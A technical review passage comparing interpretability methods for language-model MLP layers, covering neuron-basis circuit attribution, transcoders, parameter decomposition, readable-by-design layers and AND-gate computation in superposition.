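Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They compare a prompt $x$, such as "The parents", with a counterpart $x'$, "The parent". The metric $m$ is the model's raw score for the right verb form ("are") minus its score for the wrong one ("is"). A neuron with activation $v$ then gets the attribution

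$$\text{Attr}(v)=\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

which is large if the neuron responds differently to the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to it.

The result depends on how one takes the derivative. Earlier work mostly averaged it over several steps between $x'$ and $x$. Arora and colleagues get better circuits from a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally and then treats certain factors as constants, fixed at their values on that prompt: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization step, and a factor $s$ inside each gate. (In Llama, $\sigma(g)$ is $g$ times a sigmoid of $g$, and $s$ is that sigmoid.) A gated neuron is then the product $a=s\,g\,u$, and multiplying its gradient by the input gives

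$$x\cdot\nabla_x a = s\,\big(u\,w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x+g\,w_{\text{up}}\cdot x\big)=2\,s\,g\,u=2a$$

RelP halves the gradient at each product because otherwise the inputs' contributions would add up to twice the neuron's output, and a path through three MLP layers would be counted eight times.

Holding these factors constant makes the arithmetic between neurons linear, which had been a main attraction of transcoders. But it does so for one prompt at a time. Leaving out normalization, the direct contribution of neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is

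$$\tfrac12\,a_i\,s_j\big[u_j\,(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot w_{\text{down},i})+g_j\,(w_{\text{up},j}\cdot w_{\text{down},i})\big]$$

Both dot products depend only on the weights, but $u_j$ and $g_j$ mix them differently on every prompt. Two transcoder latents, by contrast, have a single fixed dot product between them.

### How small the circuits are

Arora and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject. For each kind they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and checked the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and computed

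$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every unit set to its average. If the full model favors the right verb by 4, the circuit alone by 3.6, and the fully averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps the rest, so the ideal value is 0.

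Both measures were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, in a model that has about 459,000 at each token position. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller, even though they could include the SAE's error as a node. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Part of the earlier pessimism about neurons came from a weak baseline. Previous circuit studies had often treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, and circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. No comparable operation singles out the entries of the output vector.

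The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model, although choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand may have biased the groups toward what the researchers expected.

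Gemma 3 27B shows signs of distress when users keep rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same kind of attribution to this behavior and found 41 relevant neurons. When they multiplied these neurons' output weights by −4, the average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, and scores on two general benchmarks did not change.

The agreement experiments compared neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) had compared them with both. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, keeping the ten strongest neurons gave an automated interpretability score of 0.77, against 0.79 for a transcoder. A model with random weights scored 0.68, so the measure doesn't separate good units from bad ones very well. One of the researchers also inspected 50 units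 of each type without knowing which type they were, and found a clear pattern in 27 of the transcoder latents and 18 of the neurons from the top-ten method. Most of the difference came from latents that respond to surface features such as a particular word.

### Pruned neurons as a replacement layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare neurons with transcoders as replacements for the MLP. They count each gated neuron as two units, because its strong activations can have either sign and each sign has its own effective encoder direction. On each token they keep the $k$ strongest units, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. This turns each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B into a narrow transcoder with 20,480 latents.

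Without further training, the pruned MLP is a bad replacement. On Gemma 3 4B, its KL divergence is high and its FVU exceeds 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the normalization Gemma 3 applies after each MLP is the cause. Normalization would scale the pruned output back up to full length, including its errors. If the true and pruned outputs have equal length, a mean of zero and a cosine similarity of $c$, the FVU is $2-2c$, which exceeds 1 whenever $c$ is below 0.5.

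They therefore trained a linear correction of the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{recon}}\,y+b$$

The matrix starts as the identity, and training minimizes a mixture of FVU and KL divergence. The choice of neurons and their activations stay fixed, and only what the neurons write changes. Across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested, this correction brought KL divergence below that of transcoders but left FVU substantially higher.

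They then added a linear skip connection from the layer's input and, in another version, an extra output vector for each neuron and sign. Both additions lowered FVU but not KL divergence. On Gemma 3 4B, the additions closed part of the gap in FVU. In the comparison across models, the version with a skip connection had lower FVU than the transcoders.

The comparison favors neurons because only they received the linear correction, which has about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B and was trained against the model's own predictions. Fitting the same linear map to a transcoder's output, with the same objective, would be an easy control and might reduce the gap considerably. Still, the result shows that the top neurons carry most of the information needed for the model's predictions, in a form that a linear map can use.

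### Whether the missing variance matters

FVU and KL divergence weigh the same error differently. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the replacement's output and the MLP's. FVU grows with $\|\varepsilon\|^2$, whatever direction the error takes. For small errors,

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top F\,\varepsilon$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to each direction of the output.

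Suppose an MLP writes along two directions, with variance 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Changes along the first direction don't affect the model's predictions, while changes along the second do, with $F=0.2$.

| Replacement | FVU | Approximate KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact on the first direction, constant on the second | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant on the first direction, exact on the second | 0.9 | 0 |

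The replacement with nine times the error preserves the predictions perfectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski interpret their results similarly. They reason that the additions that lowered FVU without lowering KL divergence must have recovered variance that hardly affects predictions, and they infer that some of what transcoders learn is also variance of this kind.

The two measures also rank transcoders differently. With 32 active latents, a transcoder that started from neuron directions had an FVU of 0.209 and a KL divergence of 1.16, while one that started from random directions had a lower FVU (0.195) but a higher KL divergence (1.29).

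Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the same conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They searched for the part of a model's computation, of a given size, that best approximates the model's full output, and found that a small part is enough to reconstruct the most probable next tokens.

The missing variance can still matter. Transcoders leave less variance unexplained than corrected neurons do but have higher KL divergence, so some of what they miss must affect predictions. An average over web text can also hide large effects on rare tokens. If a direction matters on one token in 100,000 and losing it adds 5 to the KL divergence there, the average rises by only 0.00005. Someone investigating a rare behavior, such as the refusal that Ameisen and colleagues could not trace through error nodes, may need that direction.

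### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared attribution graphs from transcoders and from neurons, and found that many latents closely match a neuron. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder has a high cosine similarity to one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder has a high similarity to the same neuron's output vector. The cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7 is not entirely arbitrary, because these latents form a separate cluster in most transcoders.

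Neuron features are a minority of latents but fire much more often than the others. The table shows their share in some of the open transcoders, using a cut-off of 0.6 and a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Latents per layer | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
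| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 164,000 | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

These figures are relatively high. With a cut-off of 0.7, and averaged over the second half of each model, the share of activations ranged from 14 to 59 percent across 13 transcoders and exceeded half in seven. Ye and colleagues had found far less overlap: 66 percent of their transcoder's latents had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron's output vector. But they counted only positive similarity, so they would have missed latents that match a neuron's negative activations.

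Neuron features also behave like their neurons. A typical neuron feature fires on about a third of the tokens that strongly activate its neuron, and the neuron's activation is a good predictor of when the feature will fire. In one case study, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents in Gemma 3 4B that track how far along a line of text the current token is. Seven of the eight clearest followed the response curve of a single neuron.

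Each active latent contributes its own term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could split the sum into neuron features and all other latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the whole transcoder's alignment of about 0.3, while the other latents together reached about 0.05.

This isn't true by definition. The best rank-one match to the MLP's Jacobian comes from the Jacobian's largest singular value, and the directions of that match will usually combine many neurons. A latent that captured a strong feature spread over many neurons could align better than any copy of a single neuron, but few latents seem to do so. A faithful latent for a weak feature would also score low, so the 0.05 doesn't prove that the other latents are all artifacts. Comparisons with the pruned MLP also need some caution, because its Jacobian consists of terms from the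 sum it has to match.

In a preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents that write mostly to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. This fits the suspicion that connections to later layers skip steps the model takes.

### Latents that return with a new random seed

If a latent reflects something in the model, it should appear again in a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with 64 active latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7.

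| Width | Stable latents | Neuron features | Both | Stable latents' share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Increasing the width from 256,000 latents to a million added only 1,600 stable ones. At the largest width, about 86 percent of activations came from latents that the other run did not reproduce.

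Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that the final count of 22,000 stable latents is close to 20,480, the number of neurons when each is counted once per sign. The match is partly a coincidence, because only 10,500 of those latents are neuron features. More than half of the stable latents at that width correspond to no single neuron.

A different training recipe gives a result that fits this view less well. With JumpReLU, about 30 active latents and a width of 262,000, the same test found 67,000 stable latents but only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 latents therefore recurred without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these latents but do not explain them. If they are real combinations of neurons, transcoders find a good deal that is not visible in the neuron basis. They could also be directions that the data and the sparsity penalty favor, regardless of what the MLP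 computes. Measuring the Jacobian alignment of these latents would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Latents that stay near their starting point

In the TopK transcoders, many latents hardly learned an encoder direction of their own. Latents that were not neuron features ended training with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random initial encoder, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. For neuron features the median was close to zero, so their encoders had turned away from their initial directions and towards a neuron.

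TopK is a partial explanation, since a latent outside the top $k$ gets no direct training signal on that token, so latents that rarely fire learn slowly. But differences in firing frequency did not fully account for the pattern. With JumpReLU, most active latents moved far from their initial direction whether or not they resembled a neuron, so the tendency to stay near that direction comes from the training recipe and not from transcoders in general.

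SAE latents can get good interpretability scores even when their directions are close to random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which they froze some directions at random values or kept them near their random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. They explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent. Whether the same holds for transcoders is an open question, but a good interpretability score is weak evidence that training has found a direction the model uses.

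Inertia also helps explain the result of neuron initialization, in which Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders near neuron directions. Most encoders were still there after training, but they might have stayed near almost any direction they started from. The decoders are more informative because they started at zero. After training, 93 percent had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's output vector, compared with 12 percent after a random start. The alignment is loose, though, since 69 percent of latents in one such transcoder still failed the 0.6 cut-off for neuron features.

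They also tested whether individual neurons can be divided into finer units. They gave each neuron and sign 16 latents, which could fire only when that neuron was among the strongest on the token. FVU was only 0.026 higher than with an ordinary transcoder, and KL divergence was slightly lower. So a transcoder loses little when all its latents have to subdivide the activity of individual neurons.

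### What neurons miss

Transcoders have a clear advantage for specific, rare concepts. Standard probing tests, in which a classifier has to recognize a concept from one or a few units, did not clearly show this. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight models on a suite of 113 such tasks, and neurons matched or beat transcoders in every model, except on tasks about two-word phrases. They therefore collected 1,500 more phrases, such as "social security", and probed the first six layers.

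Single neurons could still tell the examples apart quite well. But in Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder latent contained the phrase for 75.6 percent of phrases, compared with almost none for the selected neuron. A neuron can be useful to a classifier without representing the concept, which also casts some doubt on the neurons' success in the other 113 tasks.

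The transcoder's advantage depends on how it was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7 percent for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6 percent for a plain TopK one. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, reached 20.1 percent, perhaps because such models have so many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the dense models represent these phrases as units, even where a transcoder does.

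Neurons also become harder to interpret at activations below their peak. In one test, a language model received ten text excerpts for each of two units and had to match a further excerpt to the correct unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the latents' when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

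A case from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B shows how a transcoder can help. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons respond to the word. One also fires on "transparent", another on colors in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents whose top examples contained only the word "red". The decoder of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors:

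$$d\approx 0.68\,n_1+0.38\,n_2+0.15\,n_3+0.09\,n_4$$

The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the latent's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. A researcher reading the neurons one at a time would have to notice that they have "red" in common.

The case for neurons is also weaker in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40 percent of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one. In the first third, they never made up more than 33 percent, and their share fell as the researchers pruned the graphs more heavily. This could matter a good deal because the small part of the computation that Kervadec and colleagues found sufficient for the most likely tokens is mostly in early layers. At 10 to 100 units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also attributed more of the output to interpretable nodes than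 neuron graphs did, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not.

All of this concerns strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not characterize the weak ones, although most of a neuron's activations are close to zero, and they offer no way to read a feature that dozens or hundreds of neurons represent together. One of their experiments suggests that such combinations could represent a lot. They trained narrower gated MLPs to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The narrowest, with an eighth of the neurons, reproduced about 85 percent of the output's variance, yet fewer than 1 percent of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it.

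## The view that weights should be decomposed or trained to be readable

Transcoders, MOLTs and pruned neurons all describe a layer by which units respond to an input and what those units add to the output. Supporters of the fifth view think this can miss how the layer works, because the computation is in the weights. They want to decompose the weights directly, or to train models whose weights are simple enough to read. So far, researchers have decomposed only small models, and a layer trained to be readable explains only the model it was trained in.

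### What activations leave out

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research argued that decomposing activations in isolation will probably find structure that the model itself doesn't use. They defined the model's own features roughly as the parts that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible, and described four ways a dictionary could miss them.

Activations carry structure from the data whether or not the model uses it. Suppose a model computes some function of $x$ and $y$, and the point $(x,y)$ always lies on a complicated curve in its data. The activations then follow a curve too, and a dictionary will describe that curve even if the model treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated.

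A dictionary can also divide a curve differently than the model does. A sparse autoencoder might cover a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, one for each short segment. Later layers might read the same curve through 100 directions that separate points coarsely along most of it and finely along the few stretches that matter.

Sparsity can favor the wrong units. If later layers read color and shape separately, the natural latents are blue, red, square and circle, two of which are active for each object. Latents for "blue square", "red circle" and the other combinations need only one active per object, so training for sparsity favors them. Combined latents aren't always sparser. If three features were active in each of two such groups, separate latents would have an L0 of 6 and combined ones an L0 of 9. In either case, we can't tell from L0 which set the model uses.

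The problem that bears most directly on MLP layers is function approximation. Suppose a layer approximates $x^2$ with ten ReLU neurons:

$$x^2\approx w_{\text{out}}\cdot a(x),\qquad a_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i x+b_i)$$

As $x$ changes, the vector $a(x)$ follows a path in ten-dimensional space, and the path bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The rest of the model receives only the component along $w_{\text{out}}$. A sparse autoencoder trained on $a(x)$ would describe the path but probably never return $w_{\text{out}}$, because that direction is special only because the next matrix projects onto it.

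One commenter pointed out that gradients do contain the missing information. If $L$ is any quantity that the model computes from the output $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac{dL}{dy}\,w_{\text{out}}$$

which is a multiple of $w_{\text{out}}$ on every input.

With a single output, a researcher could read $w_{\text{out}}$ from the weights. The Apollo researchers therefore imagined a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each, and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Giving each function its own ten-dimensional subspace would take 800,000 dimensions, so the subspaces have to overlap. Perhaps one direction in each subspace matters. A dictionary would return many directions that seem related to some subtask but interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

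Transcoders avoid part of this problem because they predict the layer's output without describing its hidden neurons. The Apollo researchers considered them a step in the right direction. But they wrote in the comments that ordinary transcoders could probably manage the example but would struggle, because they need many latents to form one square. (The earlier construction needed ten for an error of 0.01.) They also agreed that transcoders share some of the other problems. If an MLP only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder will still split the curve into segments and learn to rotate each one.

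Some commenters thought the argument proved less than claimed. One said that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is already valuable, even if the model's own units are different. The reply was that the same defence works for raw neurons. They have no reconstruction error, and every feature is some combination of them, so the entire task of a decomposition is to find the right combinations. Another commenter suggested changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. Passing this test is some evidence, but a direction close to the right one would pass it too.

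The best objection to this view was that a person could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether the classifier is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Later methods partly meet this objection by using data to decide how to divide the weights.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components:

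$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

Each component has the same length as $\theta$ and can include weights from any layer. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few matrices.

On each input, training runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network again, using the sum of the $k$ components with the highest estimates as the weights. The loss penalizes differences between the two outputs, differences between $\theta$ and the sum of all the components, and high-rank components.

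This method differs from a transcoder because its components must sum to the layer's weights. If a layer just applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep improving its sparsity by adding narrower latents. Adding components brings no such gain when they must sum to the map, so Braun and colleagues expect a single component for the whole map. The decomposition also keeps the layer's own nonlinearity, which a transcoder can only approximate.

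They tested the method on toy networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions and restores them:

$$\hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

When only feature $c$ is present, only column $c$ of $W$ matters. The correct decomposition is therefore five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. The method found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, although they were about 11 percent too small. Singular value decomposition could not have found them, because it gives at most two pieces for a rank-two matrix like $W$.

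A network that is harder to decompose computes $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions, even when the neurons were split between two layers, but some components also contained part of a second function. The method was impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network and the results depend heavily on choosing the right $k$.

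### Switching parts off at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved both of these problems. They split each weight matrix separately into pieces of rank one:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^\top$$

There can be more pieces than the rank of $W$, which allows for superposition. A small network predicts how important each piece is on a given input, with a score $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

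$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays fully on, while one with a score of 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. The output has to match the original network's whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty pushes all the scores down. A piece can therefore get a low score only if it hardly matters how much of it is present.

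A layer with a single weight shows why the random amounts are necessary. Suppose the layer computes $y=2x$ and the data contain only $x=1$ and $x=3$. A useless decomposition has one piece of weight 2 for the first input, another of weight 2 for the second, and a third of weight −2 that is never important. The pieces add up to 2, and the output is right on both inputs when the unimportant pieces are fully off. But if the second piece is half on when $x=1$, the total weight is 3, so the output is 3 instead of 2. Random masks therefore rule out this kind of lookup table.

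The new method recovered the five columns almost exactly and without the shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the middle of the same network. The method had 20 pieces available for that matrix but used only two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

In the network with 100 functions, the newer method split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were generally important together, which amounts to one component of rank 50. The older method had divided the output matrix into roughly one component per function. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a poor choice of $k$, but they weren't sure of the right answer beforehand. If the correct parts are debatable in a network this small, they will be much harder to recognize in a language model.

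*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) changed the importance scoring to suit text sequences. The original scoring network could give the same score to both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", although the second probably matters more for what comes next.

### Decomposing a small language model

The largest model fully decomposed this way seems to be the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, including the embeddings, which the method did not decompose. The method adds an adversary to the random masks. On each training step, the adversary searches for the settings of the unimportant pieces that would change the output most. The method also adds a penalty on pieces that are important on many tokens, since these may combine unrelated jobs.

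The result has 9,972 pieces in use across the attention and MLP layers. About 205 of them are important at each position in the text. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different pieces switched on.

| Pieces switched on | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 |
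| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 |

All the pieces together reproduce the original model almost exactly, but using only the sparse selection gives a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Decomposing the weights therefore doesn't remove the shortfall that transcoders have. The sparse selection still loses whatever the unimportant pieces were contributing.

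The adversary can also still raise the KL divergence substantially, to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 25 after 160 steps. Some of this may be acceptable, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny effects from many unused pieces. But the researchers suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

There is good evidence that the method avoids splitting features ever more finely. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time (by a slightly different count), while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary.

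The accuracy comparison with transcoders is more mixed. The decomposition's advantage over transcoders trained on squared error disappeared once the researchers retrained the transcoders on KL divergence. When all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder receives either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders retrained on the original activations added as little as 0.18 to the loss when tested on those activations, but 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on activations with earlier transcoders' errors. The weight decomposition added 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition.

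This suggests that the retrained transcoders had learned something other than each MLP's own function. But the masks exposed the weight decomposition to many kinds of disturbance during training, while the transcoders were trained with only one. Training transcoders on a mixture of both conditions would be a fairer test.

The method can also decompose attention, which transcoders don't do. For example, one pair of pieces directs several attention heads towards recent tokens.

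Knowing which pieces matter doesn't explain how they combine. Each MLP neuron sums contributions from many pieces of the input matrix and applies its nonlinearity to the total. The researchers measured how much these pieces overlap on first-layer neurons. Most pairs overlapped little, but a few pieces overlapped with nearly all the others. The researchers call this measure crude and say it cannot settle whether the interactions are simple enough to understand.

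The model's MLPs are also ungated. In a gated MLP, the gate and the other reading would each be a sum over pieces, so a strongly active neuron would multiply two sums. Ten relevant pieces in each sum would give 100 products per neuron. The decomposition would preserve these products exactly, but someone would still have to interpret them.

The most obvious limit of the decomposition is scale. Gemma 3 4B, the subject of many of the transcoder experiments, is about 60 times larger than the decomposed model. The decomposition ran on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train that model, and each step takes several passes through the network. The transcoders in the same comparison needed 500 million tokens.

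### Training a readable layer

Braun and colleagues also suggested building models that are already divided into parts. Schug's sparse linear experts, a design called sgatlin, do this for the MLP layer. Once the router has set the scores, or gating weights, for a token, each of the layer's 16 parallel mixtures just multiplies the token's vector by a single matrix. To reduce the compute needed to choose among 10,000 neurons, the layer computes two lists of 100 scores and gives each neuron one score from each list.

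These models predicted text at least as well as dense ones trained with the same number of arithmetic operations, and adding a nonlinearity to the neurons made them worse. The comparison did not equalize running time, though. Current chips run dense layers more efficiently, so training these models could well take longer in practice.

Schug used a four-layer model trained on children's stories to test how readable the layer is. The gating weights fully determine which matrices the layer applies, so two tokens with similar gating weights go through similar computations. Names clustered near pronouns, and the computation for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", the nearest matches were distant and had no clear connection.

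A small study of factual recall went further and swapped computations between prompts. Schug collected pairs such as "turtle" and "slow" from the stories and gave the model prompts like "The turtle was". He then replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun, while leaving the data flowing through the layer alone. If $m$ is the model's score for the original adjective minus its score for the other noun's adjective, the effect of the swap is

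$$\frac{m(\text{swapped})-m(\text{original})}{m(\text{other prompt})-m(\text{original})}$$

If $m$ is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the other prompt and 2 after the swap, the effect is 0.25. The measured effects were moderate, and they were larger at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model looks up the fact as soon as it reads the noun. Swapping the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but swapping all four had a much larger effect.

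The study shows that the gating weights carry some factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person can interpret an individual neuron, because Schug interpreted a token's computation mainly by finding other tokens with similar computations. The neurons still read from and write to every entry of the residual stream.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a neuron that reads a 2,560-entry vector has only two or three inputs, which a person can follow one by one. For simple tasks, the researchers could prune the model down to small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts.

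At a given size, models with sparser weights were easier to understand but predicted text less well. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

As with bilinear layers, retraining a model to make it readable means explaining a different model. Reading a sgatlin layer, a weight-sparse transformer or the Sparse Transformer testbed reveals nothing certain about how Gemma 3 4B handles the same prompt. The OpenAI researchers have early results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, which might eventually help. Otherwise, developers would have to build their main models to be readable from the start. Sgatlin performed well for its compute, which gives them some reason to do so, but with weight-sparse transformers they would currently sacrifice too much capability.

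## Does a layer compute more AND-gates than a transcoder can list?

The benefit of replacing transcoders depends on what ordinary MLP layers compute. The worst case for a transcoder is a layer that computes ANDs of a huge number of feature pairs and spreads them across shared neurons, because the transcoder would need a latent for each pair. Such layers can exist in theory, and small networks learn something similar under the right training conditions. The evidence that language models do so is thin and indirect.

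### One latent per AND

If two features $a$ and $b$ are always 0 or 1, a single latent can compute their AND exactly. The last two rows of the table show how the latent fails when the features vary in strength.

| $a$ | $b$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | Both present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

The latent's activation depends only on the sum, so one strong feature can produce the same activation as two ordinary ones. Moving the threshold helps if strengths don't vary much. Suppose that a feature has a strength between $l$ and $h$ when present. The threshold must be at least $h$ so that one strong feature doesn't activate the latent, and below $2l$ so that two weak features do. A single latent can therefore detect the AND only if $h<2l$. Giving the two features different weights makes the condition stricter.

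Other active features also add noise to each latent's reading. Suppose 30 of 1,000 features are active with strength 1. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, 435 have both features present and 29,100 have exactly one. If the features have random directions in a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.15. For a pair with one feature present, the reading is 1 plus this noise, so a latent with a threshold of 1 fires by mistake half the time. This produces about 14,500 false activations, compared with 435 true ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 cuts the false activations to about 15, so the interference is manageable as long as the features are close to binary.

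### How neurons can share ANDs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Its simplest construction works as follows.

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It fires only if at least two features in its subset are active.
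2. To find the AND of features $j$ and $k$, take all the neurons whose subsets contain both and average their activations.
3. If $j$ and $k$ are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron outputs something only if its subset happens to contain other active features.
4. Few features are active at once, and the subsets have little in common apart from $j$ and $k$. These accidents are therefore rare, and the average is close to 1 or 0.

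For example, if a layer has 10,240 neurons, like an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, and each neuron reads 3 percent of the 1,000 features, then a given pair of features shares about nine neurons. The table shows the expected average for a pair.

| Active features in total | Both in the pair | One in the pair | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 1.84 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The readout works well with three active features. With 30, the averages also fluctuate by about 0.3 from pair to pair, and pairs with one feature present outnumber pairs with both by 67 to 1. A threshold halfway between 0.87 and 1.84 would therefore let through more false ANDs than true ones.

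The theorems assume binary features, at most $s$ of which are active on any input, with $s$ fixed as the number of features $m$ grows. Every AND must be readable to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$. In the main result, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons can compute the AND of every pair, up to powers of $\log m$, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. For 1,000 features, $m^{2/3}$ is 100. For a single layer, Hänni and colleagues state that about $\sqrt m$ neurons are enough, or only a power of $\log m$ if each feature has its own input coordinate. Their deep networks compute $m$ gates at a time with a width of about $m^{2/3}s^2$, and use extra layers between these computations to remove accumulated errors.

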